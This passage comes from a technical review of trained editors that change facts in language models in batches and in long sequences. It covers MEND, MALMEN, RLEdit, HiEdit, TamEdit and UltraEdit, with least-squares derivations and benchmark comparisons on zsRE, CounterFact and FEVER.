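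To make a batch of edits, MEND computes a weight change for each edit separately, then adds the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base with zsRE questions and compared it with the editable training of Sinitsin and colleagues. They trained both methods on batches the same size as the test batches.

| Edits in the batch | MEND: edit success | MEND: fall in accuracy | Editable training: edit success | Editable training: fall in accuracy |
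| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 | <0.001 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

MEND performs far better than editable training when making many edits at once, but at 125 edits a third of its answers are wrong. For 25 edits, the paper's text reports 96 per cent success and an accuracy loss below 1 per cent, but its table shows 89 per cent and 1.1 per cent. Tan and colleagues use the table's figures in their comparison.

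A matrix with a single row shows why adding the weight changes from separate edits fails. One edit has the input $(1, 0)$ and should raise the output by 1. Another has the input $(1, 1)$ and should lower the output by 1. The weight changes $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$ each work when applied alone, but their sum, $(0.5, -0.5)$, changes the two outputs by 0.5 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. The weight change $(1, -2)$ satisfies both edits, since it changes the outputs by $1$ and $1 - 2 = -1$.

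In general, if each edit has one token, the sum changes the output for edit $j$ by

$$\Delta W u_j = -\alpha\,\tilde\delta_j\,(\tilde u_j^\top u_j) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} \tilde\delta_i\,(\tilde u_i^\top u_j).$$

The part before the sum is the change that edit $j$ needs, and the sum is interference from the other edits. Suppose each of the others moves the output by 5 per cent of the needed change, in a random direction. The sum of random changes grows roughly with the square root of their number, so the interference is about a quarter of the needed change in a batch of 25, more than half in one of 125, and five times the needed change in one of 10,000. Training on batches pushes the editor toward keeping the products $\tilde u_i^\top u_j$ small, but the editor transforms each edit without any information about the rest of the batch.

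MEND's scores also depend on how its training balances edit success against locality. Mitchell and colleagues gave the edit loss a weight of 0.1. When Tan and colleagues retrained MEND for batches and weighted the edit and locality losses equally, edit success rose from 0.89 to 0.98 at 25 edits and from 0.67 to 0.91 at 125 edits. But the model's accuracy on other inputs fell by 0.040 at 125 edits, compared with 0.012 before the retraining.

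In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested MEND with many more edits, up to 10,000 on GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the edits were true facts from zsRE.

| Method | Edits | Rewordings | Unrelated facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

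After MEND's update, the model got fewer of the 10,000 facts right than before. Plain fine-tuning did much better than either MEND or ROME, probably because it optimises all the facts together, as Meng and colleagues suggest. On CounterFact, MEND lost all effect before the batch reached 1,000 edits.

This test put MEND at a disadvantage because Meng and colleagues reused an existing editor that, as Tan and colleagues point out, had been trained only on single edits. The test used batches thousands of times larger. An editor trained on large batches might have done better.

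### Finding one weight change for the whole batch

MALMEN keeps MEND's network but changes how the separate results are combined. It edits only the narrowing matrix of the feed-forward part in each of the last six layers of BERT-base, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each matrix, it handles a whole batch of edits as follows.

1. Run the base model on all the edits, and keep the layer input $u_j$ and output gradient $\delta_j$ for every token $j$ that produces part of an answer.
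2. Pass each pair through the editor to get $\tilde u_j$ and $\tilde\delta_j$, as in MEND.
3. Compute $d_j = -\alpha\,\tilde\delta_j\,(\tilde u_j^\top u_j)$, the output change that MEND's update for this token would cause on its own.
4. Find the one weight change $S$ that comes closest to causing all of these output changes.

The last step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $U$ be the layer inputs and the columns of $D$ the wanted output changes. MALMEN minimises

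$$\|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda \|S\|^2,$$

where the first term is the total squared error and the second penalises large weight changes. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $S$ is zero, so $(SU - D)U^\top + \lambda S = 0$, which gives

$$S = D U^\top (U U^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

For the two edits above, the columns of $U$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and $D = (1, -1)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula becomes

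$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the weight change that satisfies both. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it gives about $(0.76, -1.60)$. The outputs then change by 0.76 and −0.84, so each edit loses some strength, but the smaller weight change is also likely to disturb other questions less.

The formula often needs the regulariser $\lambda$. In BERT-base, $u$ has 3,072 entries, but a batch of 512 edits supplies only 512 layer inputs, so $UU^\top$ has no inverse and infinitely many weight changes fit the batch equally well. Adding $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible and selects a small weight change. MALMEN learns a separate $\lambda$ for each edited matrix by gradient descent, together with the editor's weights.

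The change of method also alters what the editor controls. In MEND, the direction of $\tilde u$ determines which other questions an edit affects. MALMEN uses $\tilde u_j$ only in the product $\tilde u_j^\top u_j$, a single number. For any layer input $x$, the output changes by

$$Sx = \sum_j d_j\, c_j, \qquad c = U^\top (UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} x,$$

so the strength $c_j$ with which edit $j$ affects $x$ depends on the original layer inputs and $\lambda$, and not on the editor network. The network can still choose the size and direction of each $d_j$. If an unrelated question has nearly the same layer input as an edit, the network can no longer separate the two by reshaping $u$.

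MEMIT solves almost the same problem. Its weight change is

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1},$$

where $K$ contains the layer inputs, $R$ the wanted output changes, and $C_0$ is a multiple of the average of $uu^\top$ over ordinary text. MEMIT finds the wanted changes by running gradient descent separately for each fact, whereas MALMEN's editor predicts them in one pass. Where MEMIT uses $C_0$ to protect common layer inputs, MALMEN has $\lambda I$, which penalises changes in all directions equally, so the editor has to learn to protect unrelated questions through its training loss.

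Least squares can't fit every batch exactly. In GPT-J, $u$ has 16,384 entries, so at most 16,384 layer inputs can be linearly independent. When a batch has more inputs than that, usually no single weight change can produce the desired output change for all of them, and the formula gives an approximate fit.

Two edits can also conflict if their inputs are too similar. If both reach the matrix as $(1, 0)$, and one should raise the output by 1 while the other lowers it by 1, the best compromise is no change. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found this problem in MEMIT, which takes the layer input at the end of the subject's name. MEMIT's success rate fell sharply with only two edits when they shared a subject, but showed no significant decline even with 100 edits to different subjects. MALMEN takes its inputs where the model produces the answer, after the model has processed the whole question, so the inputs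 for a person's birthplace and employer should differ more. Tan and colleagues did not test batches of edits that share a subject.

MALMEN makes a further approximation when it edits six layers at once. A change in one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it, but MALMEN computes all six changes from the original inputs. MEMIT avoids this by editing the layers from lowest to highest and recomputing the inputs after each one. Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning has the same mismatch but doesn't fail because of it, and that editing more layers usually improves their results.

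### Training on large batches with limited memory

Training MEND involves backpropagating through the edited base model into the editor. For a large batch of edits, this requires storing the editor's intermediate results for every token at every edited matrix, which soon fills a GPU's memory.

MALMEN splits the calculation at the weight change. It first runs the editor without storing intermediate results and applies the weight change. It then runs the edited model on the rewordings and unrelated inputs in small groups, adding up the gradient $G$ of the loss with respect to each edited matrix. From $G$, the chain rule gives the gradient for each wanted output change:

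$$g_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = G\,(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} u_j.$$

In the second stage, MALMEN runs the editor again, also in small groups, and backpropagates the substitute loss

$$\tilde L = \sum_j g_j^\top d_j,$$

treating each $g_j$ as a constant. The gradient of $\tilde L$ with respect to the editor's weights is $\sum_j g_j^\top\, \partial d_j / \partial \phi$, exactly what the chain rule gives for the original loss. The split therefore loses no accuracy, and neither network has to process the whole batch at once.

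The gradient $G$ is the same size for any batch, 67 million numbers per edited matrix in GPT-J, but the saved layer inputs and output gradients still grow with the batch. Across six matrices of GPT-J, they take up about half a megabyte per answer token at 32 bits, or 8 gigabytes for 16,384 one-token answers. Tan and colleagues measured memory use on GPT-2 for batches of up to 8,192 edits. Memory use grew slowly with MALMEN, but MEND's training method quickly ran out of memory.

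### MALMEN on four models

Tan and colleagues tested BERT-base on fact-checking and GPT-2, T5-XL and GPT-J on zsRE questions. They changed one design choice at a time to isolate its effect, using batches of 512 edits. The figures are percentages of correct outputs.

| Version | BERT-base: edits | BERT-base: rewordings | BERT-base: unrelated | GPT-2: edits | GPT-2: rewordings | GPT-2: unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
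| MALMEN | 93.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 16.5 |
| Adding instead of least squares | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| No regulariser | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Editing the widening matrix | 50.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 15.8 |
| Using all tokens | 97.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 16.6 |

Replacing least squares with addition nearly halves the success rate on GPT-2. On BERT-base, it also lowers accuracy on unrelated verdicts from 89.5 to 72.9 per cent. Without the regulariser, training on BERT-base stopped with an error because the matrix had no inverse.

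Tan and colleagues also measured the interference directly on GPT-2. For each edit, they took the distance between the output change it gets and the one it needs, and divided that by the size of the needed change. By this measure, adding gives errors of 0.5 and 1 in the single-row example, an average of 0.75. On GPT-2, the average error grew with batch size under both methods, but it was about a thousand times smaller with least squares.

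The locality scores for GPT-2 are not very informative, because it answers so few of the unrelated questions correctly. BERT-base is a better test. Each of its edits reverses a verdict the model had learned, so a model that reversed all its verdicts would succeed on every edit but fail on the unrelated claims.

On GPT-J, MALMEN made 8,192 edits at once with 99.7 per cent success on the edits and 92.8 per cent on rewordings, and answered 25.1 per cent of unrelated questions correctly. Using all tokens, which had helped BERT-base at 512 edits, lowered success to 94.0 per cent on the edits and 85.5 per cent on rewordings. Each extra token adds a constraint to the least-squares problem, and with a batch this large the solution can satisfy few more.

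Tan and colleagues also gradually increased the batch size, to 4,096 edits on BERT-base and GPT-2 and 16,384 on T5-XL and GPT-J. At similar scores, MALMEN could make more than ten times as many edits as a version of MEND retrained on batches on BERT-base and GPT-2, and more than a hundred times as many on GPT-J. It also outperformed MEMIT overall on GPT-J, in about a third of the time even with training included. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was less than two percentage points below the best method's. MALMEN had an advantage over MEMIT in this test because its editor had been trained on other zsRE questions of the same form.

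The answers that T5-XL still got wrong were often off by a single word or word fragment. After one batch, the model gave the launch date of the satellite Kosmos 611 as 28 September 1973 instead of 28 November. It also placed the characters of *Sex and the City* in "San York City" and credited a record for platinum albums to "Michael/DC" instead of AC/DC, though neither question was part of the batch. MALMEN computes a separate output change for each answer token, so one token can be wrong even when the tokens around it are right. Scoring by token, as Tan and colleagues do in their main tests, gives such answers partial credit.

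The tests include reworded questions but not reversed ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that editing a model to give the capital of France does not help it answer "Of what country is Paris the capital?"

### Retests on Llama-3 and Gemma-2

MALMEN has since become a common baseline for batch editing. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), for example, includes it as the only trained editor among seven methods. *EMSEdit* contains the most direct retest of large batches and also proposes a change to the method. It applies a weight change, computes new gradients on the changed model, and passes these through the editor again. The second pass can correct errors left by the first, including those caused by interference between edits.

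The table gives percentages for the edits, their rewordings and the questions whose answers should not change, in that order.

| Test and method | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE, 16,384 edits: fine-tuning | 26.9 / 26.2 / 27.3 | 38.4 / 36.8 / 32.1 | 3.2 / 3.0 / 6.4 |
| zsRE: MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 23.6 / 22.7 / 13.2 |
| zsRE: MALMEN | 46.1 / 44.1 / 27.3 | 69.3 / 66.6 / 45.5 | 78.8 / 71.9 / 42.2 |
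| zsRE: EMSEdit | 82.7 / 72.7 / 25.8 | 84.2 / 80.9 / 49.4 | 96.6 / 90.3 / 39.3 |
| CounterFact, 8,192 edits: fine-tuning | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.2 | 7.1 / 9.6 / 89.4 | 49.7 / 31.1 / 49.3 |
| CounterFact: MEND | 44.8 / 46.6 / 54.5 | 43.7 / 45.1 / 55.8 | 15.0 / 19.3 / 80.8 |
| CounterFact: MALMEN | 66.9 / 29.6 / 75.9 | 51.1 / 29.6 / 78.4 | 94.6 / 58.9 / 62.5 |
| CounterFact: EMSEdit | 99.8 / 50.1 / 61.4 | 98.0 / 60.4 / 57.8 | 99.1 / 73.2 / 50.0 |

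MEND's updates ruined GPT-J and Llama-3 on zsRE. Its CounterFact scores for these two models are better but may not reflect any successful editing. *EMSEdit* may score CounterFact as Meng and colleagues do, by whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. If so, a model that answers at random would score about 50 per cent.

MALMEN again beats MEND on the edits themselves, but its 46 per cent on GPT-J is far below the 99.7 per cent that Tan and colleagues reported for a batch half the size. Too few training steps may be one reason. Each step uses a whole batch, so larger batches leave fewer steps for the same data. With batches of 4,096, all the training data in *EMSEdit* lasted 39 steps, and MALMEN was still improving at the end. At 16,384 edits per batch, one pass through the same data would allow only nine steps.

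EMSEdit needs much less training than MALMEN. On Llama-3 with batches of 4,096, it did better after one training step than MALMEN after all 39. An editor can't learn much in one step, so most of this advantage probably comes from the second gradient and not from a better learned rule. In batches of 8,192 zsRE edits to Llama-3, EMSEdit's success on the edits rose from 70.2 per cent with one pass to 85.9 with two and 94.6 with four, though each pass adds to the time.

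The gains come with lower locality on CounterFact, where EMSEdit scores 12 to 21 points below MALMEN on facts that should not change. Part of this gap may arise because more of EMSEdit's edits took effect. Its training may also contribute, because it penalises the size of the weight change instead of the KL divergence on unrelated inputs. A similar replacement seriously harmed KnowledgeEditor's results.

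All these scores may overstate how well the editors work in practice. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) gave edited models a task instruction, let them write until they stopped on their own, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. For single edits, average success on zsRE fell from about 96 per cent under the usual scoring to 44 per cent. The paper also tested 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on QAEdit, a set of real-world questions. MEMIT did best when it applied all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30 per cent at any batch size. The MEND software used for the paper could fit only 16 edits per batch on an 80-gigabyte GPU. The paper did not test MALMEN, whose split training was designed to remove this limit.

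## Making edits one after another

Corrections usually arrive over months, so each new edit modifies a model that earlier edits have already changed. MEND and MALMEN editors are never trained on such a model.

### Why later edits go wrong

The editor builds each weight change from a layer's inputs and output gradients, and earlier edits alter both. Changing one layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it, so only the lowest edited matrix still receives its original inputs. Any change can also alter the output gradients.

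The earlier example of MEND's network shows how this spoils an edit. The edit reached the layer as $u = (1, 2, 0)$, normalisation subtracted the average $(0, 2, 0)$, and the editor produced $\tilde u = (5, 0, 0)$, which left an unrelated question at $(0, 1, 0)$ untouched. Suppose earlier edits have doubled the second entry for every question. The edit now arrives as $(1, 4, 0)$, but the editor still subtracts the old average and produces $\tilde u = (5, 2, 0)$. The product of $\tilde u$ with the unrelated question, now at $(0, 2, 0)$, is 4 instead of 0. Its product with the edit itself rises from 5 to 13, so the weight change overshoots and moves the vectors even further for the next edit.

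Later edits can also erase earlier ones, through the same interference that occurs within a batch. MEND's training does not limit interference from later edits, and MALMEN's least-squares step does not account for previous batches. So even an editor perfectly matched to the current weights could overwrite old edits.

### Where MEND and MALMEN fail

According to *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, earlier trained editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. The paper's main test applies 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20 and scores every edit after the last batch. The table gives the zsRE results as percentages for the edits, their rewordings and unrelated questions.

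| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.8 / 8.5 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 / 9.0 / 2.1 | 46.6 / 42.5 / 19.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 / 11.1 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 44.3 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.3 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 / 87.3 / 44.8 | 84.4 / 79.8 / 37.2 | 71.1 / 67.4 / 27.4 |

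Unedited models already score between 33 and 44 per cent on such edits, so most of the scores for MEND and MALMEN mean that the sequence of edits has ruined the model.

In the retrained versions, the editor is trained again on the edited weights as the sequence proceeds, which directly tests the effect of the mismatch. Tian and colleagues, who reuse these figures, say the retraining happens after every three batches. It raises MALMEN's success on Llama by only two points and does nothing for MEND, which suggests that the mismatch isn't the only problem. Retraining can't restore overwritten edits or repair a model that is already damaged, which may be why it helps so little.

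Collapse does not always occur, however. On FEVER, the same MALMEN procedure succeeded on 94.6 per cent of 8,000 edits to Gemma and 0.01 per cent of those to Llama. This difference would fit the feedback in the example, where an editor either stays within the range it was trained on or leaves it permanently.

### RLEdit: rewarding the editor for a whole sequence

Hase and colleagues had already trained an editor on sequences of edits in 2021. Their sequences had about ten edits, so the editor learned to handle weights changed by a few earlier edits but not by thousands.

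RLEdit treats a long sequence as a decision process, a series of choices in which each one changes the situation for the next. The editor is the agent that makes the choices. At step $t$, the state consists of the current weights $W_{t-1}$ and the new edit, which together determine the fine-tuning gradient. The action is the weight change $\Delta W_t$. The reward is the negative of a loss computed after the change,

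$$r_t = -\Bigl(L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \mu^{\,t-i} L_i + \eta\,\|\Delta W_t\|^2\Bigr), \qquad L_i = L_{e,i} + \lambda_{\mathrm{loc}} L_{\mathrm{loc},i}.$$

$L_t$ combines the usual losses for edit success and locality on the current edit. The locality loss always compares the model with the original one. The sum applies the same losses to the previous $k$ edits, with weights that shrink with age. With $\mu = 0.9$, for example, an edit ten steps back would count about a third as much as the current one. The last term penalises large weight changes.

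Training then repeats the following loop.

1. Start from the original model and draw a sequence of practice edits.
2. Compute the fine-tuning gradient for the next edit on the current weights.
3. Pass it through the editor, apply the weight change and compute the reward.
4. Keep the changed weights and go on to the next edit.
5. At the end of the sequence, add up the rewards and adjust the editor by backpropagation to increase the total.

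RLEdit can differentiate its reward, because the reward is a loss on a network whose weights are known. It therefore doesn't have to find high-reward actions by trial and error, as most reinforcement learning does. In practice, this makes it close to the sequence training of Hase and colleagues, but with longer sequences and an explicit reward for preserving old edits.

This training matters more than the network itself. In the paper, applying RLEdit's training to other networks improved their scores after 2,000 edits in 20 batches, by an average of 23 per cent for MEND and 52 per cent for MALMEN. Training on sequences can also be fast. In a comparison by Tian and colleagues on one 80-gigabyte GPU, RLEdit trained in 1.2 hours and MEND in 6.8.

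RLEdit also preserved general abilities over the range tested. After 3,000 zsRE edits, the edited Llama-3-8B did about as well as the original model on six language tests, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases and answering exam questions.

### HiEdit: choosing which layers to change

HiEdit keeps RLEdit's sequence training and adds a network that chooses which layers to edit. This network receives $u$ and $\delta$ from every editable layer, scores each layer and selects the $K$ with the highest scores (half of the layers in the main results). A second network then transforms the gradient for those layers only.

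The selecting network's reward is the reward for changing the chosen layers minus the reward for changing all of them. If the loss is 0.30 with half the layers and 0.34 with all, the network receives a reward of 0.04. Picking the top $K$ layers is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so during backpropagation HiEdit treats the decisions as if they were the scores.

Wang and colleagues applied 8,000 zsRE edits one at a time and also scored the earliest edits separately. The success figures below are averages over the edits and their rewordings.

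| Editor and base model | All edits | Earliest edits | Unrelated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLEdit, Llama-3-8B | 80.5 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| HiEdit, Llama-3-8B | 81.0 | 75.2 | 48.4 |
| RLEdit, Gemma-2-9B | 67.5 | 57.7 | 25.2 |
| HiEdit, Gemma-2-9B | 80.3 | 68.7 | 32.4 |

Both editors lose some of their earliest edits as they make later ones. On Llama, HiEdit narrows the gap in score between all edits and the earliest ones from about ten points to six. It doesn't narrow the gap on Gemma, where its advantage comes from making more edits work initially.

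HiEdit's learned choice of layers matters for locality; changing fewer layers does not help by itself. When Wang and colleagues chose the layers at random on Llama, 80 to 81 per cent of edits still succeeded, but accuracy on unrelated questions was only 30 to 34 per cent, well below RLEdit's 43. It is less clear what determines the learned choice. HiEdit selected layer 13 for more than 88 per cent of 2,000 edits. It preferred layers 20 and 24 for questions about music and layers 14 and 15 for questions about disease, but that comparison rests on 32 examples. The music questions shown all ask about a singer's voice and the disease questions about a cause of death, so the network may be responding to the type of question rather than the subject.

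HiEdit's locality loss, as the paper states it, compares the edited model with the model just before the current edit, so small changes could add up without a large penalty at any step. If each edit lowered the probability of a correct unrelated answer by 0.01 percentage points, 8,000 edits would lower it by 80 points. The results on zsRE show no such decline relative to RLEdit, but those on CounterFact are worse. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, success on Llama was 32 per cent for HiEdit and 28 per cent for RLEdit. Accuracy on unrelated facts was about 11 per cent with either editor, half that of the unedited model.

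HiEdit preserved general abilities better than the other methods in this test. After 10,000 single edits with HiEdit, Llama scored close to the original model on most of the six language tests, whereas the baselines had declined sharply after 5,000. HiEdit's performance remained strong at 20,000 edits.

### TamEdit: learning a starting point for the editor

TamEdit also trains over whole sequences, but its editor takes as input the base model's final-layer vector for the last token of the edit instead of $u$ and $\delta$. A small network turns this vector into a rank-4 weight change for each edit, and TamEdit averages the changes over the batch. It uses gradients to adjust the editor itself, taking three steps on each batch of new edits before applying the weight change that the adjusted editor produces.

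Training sets the editor's starting point for these steps. Each practice sequence has up to 100 batches of up to 100 edits. At the end of a sequence, TamEdit tests the edited model on rewordings of all the edits and on questions about other subjects whose answers should not change, then updates the starting point. An editor that readjusts to the current model at every batch should be less affected by the mismatch.

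Tian and colleagues trained TamEdit on CounterFact and tested it on the other two data sets, with 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20. They took RLEdit's figures from the RLEdit paper.

| Test and base model | RLEdit | TamEdit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE, Llama-3-8B | 89.4 / 87.3 / 44.8 | 88.9 / 87.6 / 51.4 |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 71.1 / 67.4 / 27.4 | 72.6 / 65.4 / 35.3 |
| FEVER, Llama-3-8B | 95.3 / 93.6 / 70.4 | 95.5 / 94.0 / 73.9 |
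| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 89.0 / 88.3 / 73.6 | 89.3 / 88.5 / 76.3 |

TamEdit makes about as many successful edits as RLEdit and leaves more unrelated answers intact, a property called locality. The paper's headline locality gain of 14.81 per cent matches the relative gain on only one test, zsRE with Llama. The average gain over the four tests is 5.2 percentage points, which is still good for an editor trained on a different data set. This result depends on the learned starting point. With 2,000 edits to Llama, the success rate on zsRE was 88 per cent from the learned starting point and 51 per cent from a random one.

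However, TamEdit requires heavier training, which took 9.4 hours and 77 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 33 gigabytes for RLEdit. Tian and colleagues extended the zsRE test to 15,000 edits, and TamEdit kept its advantage on unrelated questions. In their six tests of general abilities, after up to 3,000 edits, TamEdit preserved those abilities about as well as RLEdit.

### Updating the averages after every edit

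In the example at the start, the edit went wrong because the editor subtracted an outdated average. Lifelong normalisation keeps that average current. Whenever a batch of $n_t$ edits arrives, it updates the mean of each entry of $u$ and $\delta$ by

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\,(\bar z_t - m_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the batch average and $N_t$ the number of edits so far, and it updates the standard deviation in a similar way. If 900 edits had a mean of 2 and the next 100 have a mean of 3, the new mean is 2.1.

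Ma and colleagues offer a theory of why this stabilises long sequences of edits. Each output gradient has a part common to all edits, perhaps a general push towards short answers, and a part specific to the edit. Suppose the common part is $(3, 0, 0)$ and two edits add $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Their gradients, $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$, have a dot product of 9, so they push the model in largely the same direction. Over 1,000 edits the common parts would add up to 3,000, while each specific part would contribute only 1. Subtracting the average gradient removes the common part and leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, whose dot product is 0. Weight changes built from these are perpendicular, so they don't accumulate in one direction.

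Dividing by the standard deviation and penalizing large weight changes in the least-squares step also limit the size of each change. Small changes move the gradients only slightly, so the average stays accurate for the next batch. Ma and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. They use it to explain why, surprisingly, edits in the second half of a sequence go better if the editor has already made those in the first half, since the early edits supply better averages for the later ones.

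Their measurements support part of the theory. On GPT-J, successive weight changes were nearly perpendicular with lifelong normalisation and far from perpendicular without it. But one assumption is hard to check. The proof requires the true averages to settle at a rate faster than $1/t$, and the evidence offered is that the running averages change less and less. They would do so anyway under the formula above, because the factor $n_t/N_t$ is $1/t$ when batches are equal in size. A running average over all past edits also responds slowly if the model shifts suddenly late in a sequence.

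Normalisation alone is not enough. Ma and colleagues count MALMEN among the methods that use it, but after about 20,000 edits in steps of 100, MALMEN scored below the unedited model on nine of their twelve combinations of model and data set.

### UltraEdit: normalisation without a trained network

UltraEdit normalises $u$ and $\delta$ in this way, rescales the result and solves the least-squares problem directly. Gu and colleagues also tested removing or changing parts of the method, using 20,000 zsRE edits in steps of 100. The table gives averages over GPT-J, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The averages for RLEdit come from separate results in the same paper, and the averages for the unedited models come from Ma and colleagues' results.

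| Version | Edits | Rewordings | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited models | 36.15 | 35.27 | 38.11 |
| UltraEdit | 84.47 | 80.19 | 41.31 |
| Without normalisation | 36.15 | 35.25 | 38.14 |
| With frozen averages | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| With scaling by $u^\top \tilde u$ | 74.27 | 70.23 | 42.18 |
| RLEdit | 79.08 | 75.83 | 29.04 |

Without normalisation, the scores drop to those of the unedited models. The edits had almost no effect, because output gradients are tiny and produce tiny weight changes unless they are rescaled. The models stayed intact, so the drop is weak evidence for Gu and colleagues' view that normalisation is important for stability. StableEdit behaves the same way in tests by Ma and colleagues, with 39.13 per cent success without normalisation and 39.14 per cent before any edits. Freezing the averages is a better test of stability, and it does make the models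 collapse. MEND's averages are also fixed, but they come from far more practice edits than UltraEdit has seen when its sequence begins.

UltraEdit keeps working over much longer sequences of edits. After two million edits, its success rate was 81 to 83 per cent on four models, close to its rate after 20,000 edits. Llama-3-8B's scores on four general tests were almost the same after 20,000 edits as before editing. Each edit to that model takes 0.07 seconds, a third of RLEdit's time.

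### Why the same baseline gets different scores

These papers all report long sequences of edits, but they divide them differently. The number of separate weight changes probably strains an editor more than the number of edits does. The table shows success on zsRE with Llama-3-8B. It includes AlphaEdit, which has no trained editor and restricts each weight change to directions that should not affect existing knowledge. Where two figures appear, the first is from Gu and colleagues and the second is from Ma and colleagues.

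| Method | 200 changes, 100 edits each | 400 changes, 20 edits each | 8,000 changes, 1 edit each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MALMEN | 3.9 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.3, 86.1 | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| RLEdit | 91.3, 91.1 | 89.4 | 81.4 |

AlphaEdit seems robust after 20,000 edits made in 200 weight changes, but nearly useless after 8,000 edits made one at a time. The number of edits per weight change may also explain why two findings about general abilities differ. Wang and colleagues saw these abilities decline sharply after 5,000 edits with the baselines, including RLEdit. Ma and colleagues found that RLEdit largely preserved them up to 30,000 edits, which took only 300 weight changes at 100 edits per step.

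Other disagreements have no such explanation. Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit succeeded on 14.3 per cent of 20,000 FEVER edits to GPT-J, made in steps of 100, while Ma and colleagues report 97.3 per cent. The lower figure is close to the unedited model's 9.6 per cent, and locality is also nearly unchanged, so the editor in that run probably never learned to make effective edits. UltraEdit's lead over RLEdit on this test shrinks from 83 points to 0.2 if the later figure, 97.3, is used. MALMEN's reported scores on FEVER with Llama also differ, from 95 per cent after 200 weight changes to 0.01 per cent after 400. Performance may collapse abruptly between those points, but a difference in how the editor was trained could also explain the gap, so a single failed run is poor evidence that a method can't work.

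### How much the trained network adds

Even with the more favourable figures for RLEdit, UltraEdit does better on most tests in the comparison by Ma and colleagues. It has the higher success rate in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and data set, with an average lead of about six points over all twelve, and the better locality score in eleven. RLEdit does better on zsRE with Llama, where it succeeds on 89.6 per cent of rewordings against UltraEdit's 87.4.

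The version of UltraEdit that scales by $u^\top \tilde u$ allows a more direct comparison, because it is close to MALMEN with a network that passes the normalised vectors through unchanged. MALMEN computes the wanted output change as $-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u^\top u)$. RLEdit's trained network does about five points better than this version of UltraEdit on edits and rewordings, but 13 points worse on unrelated questions. Gu and colleagues gain ten points of success by replacing $u^\top \tilde u$ with $\|\tilde u\|^2$, which is more than RLEdit's network adds. RLEdit may also differ in other settings, so the five points are only a rough measure of what the network contributes.

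Most of the benefit in long sequences of edits therefore seems to come from normalisation and least squares, which need no training. Using a fixed formula also avoids relying on a learned rule, which can stop suiting the model as its weights change. MALMEN's poor results suggest that a method that includes a network needs sequence training just to avoid doing harm.

These comparisons don't test everything a network could learn. RLEdit's training rewards success on rewordings and locality, but not on the consequences of an edit, and a simple formula already handles the first two fairly well. WikiBigEdit, a large set of factual edits from Wikidata, includes questions that take more than one step of reasoning. After 17,000 edits to Mistral-7B, Gu and colleagues measured accuracy on these questions at 35.8 per cent for UltraEdit and 22.4 per cent for RLEdit. The unedited model gets about 30 per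 cent, judging by the version of StableEdit whose edits had no effect. A fairer test of a trained network would combine RLEdit's long sequences with PropMEND's questions about consequences, and compare the result with UltraEdit on the same edits.
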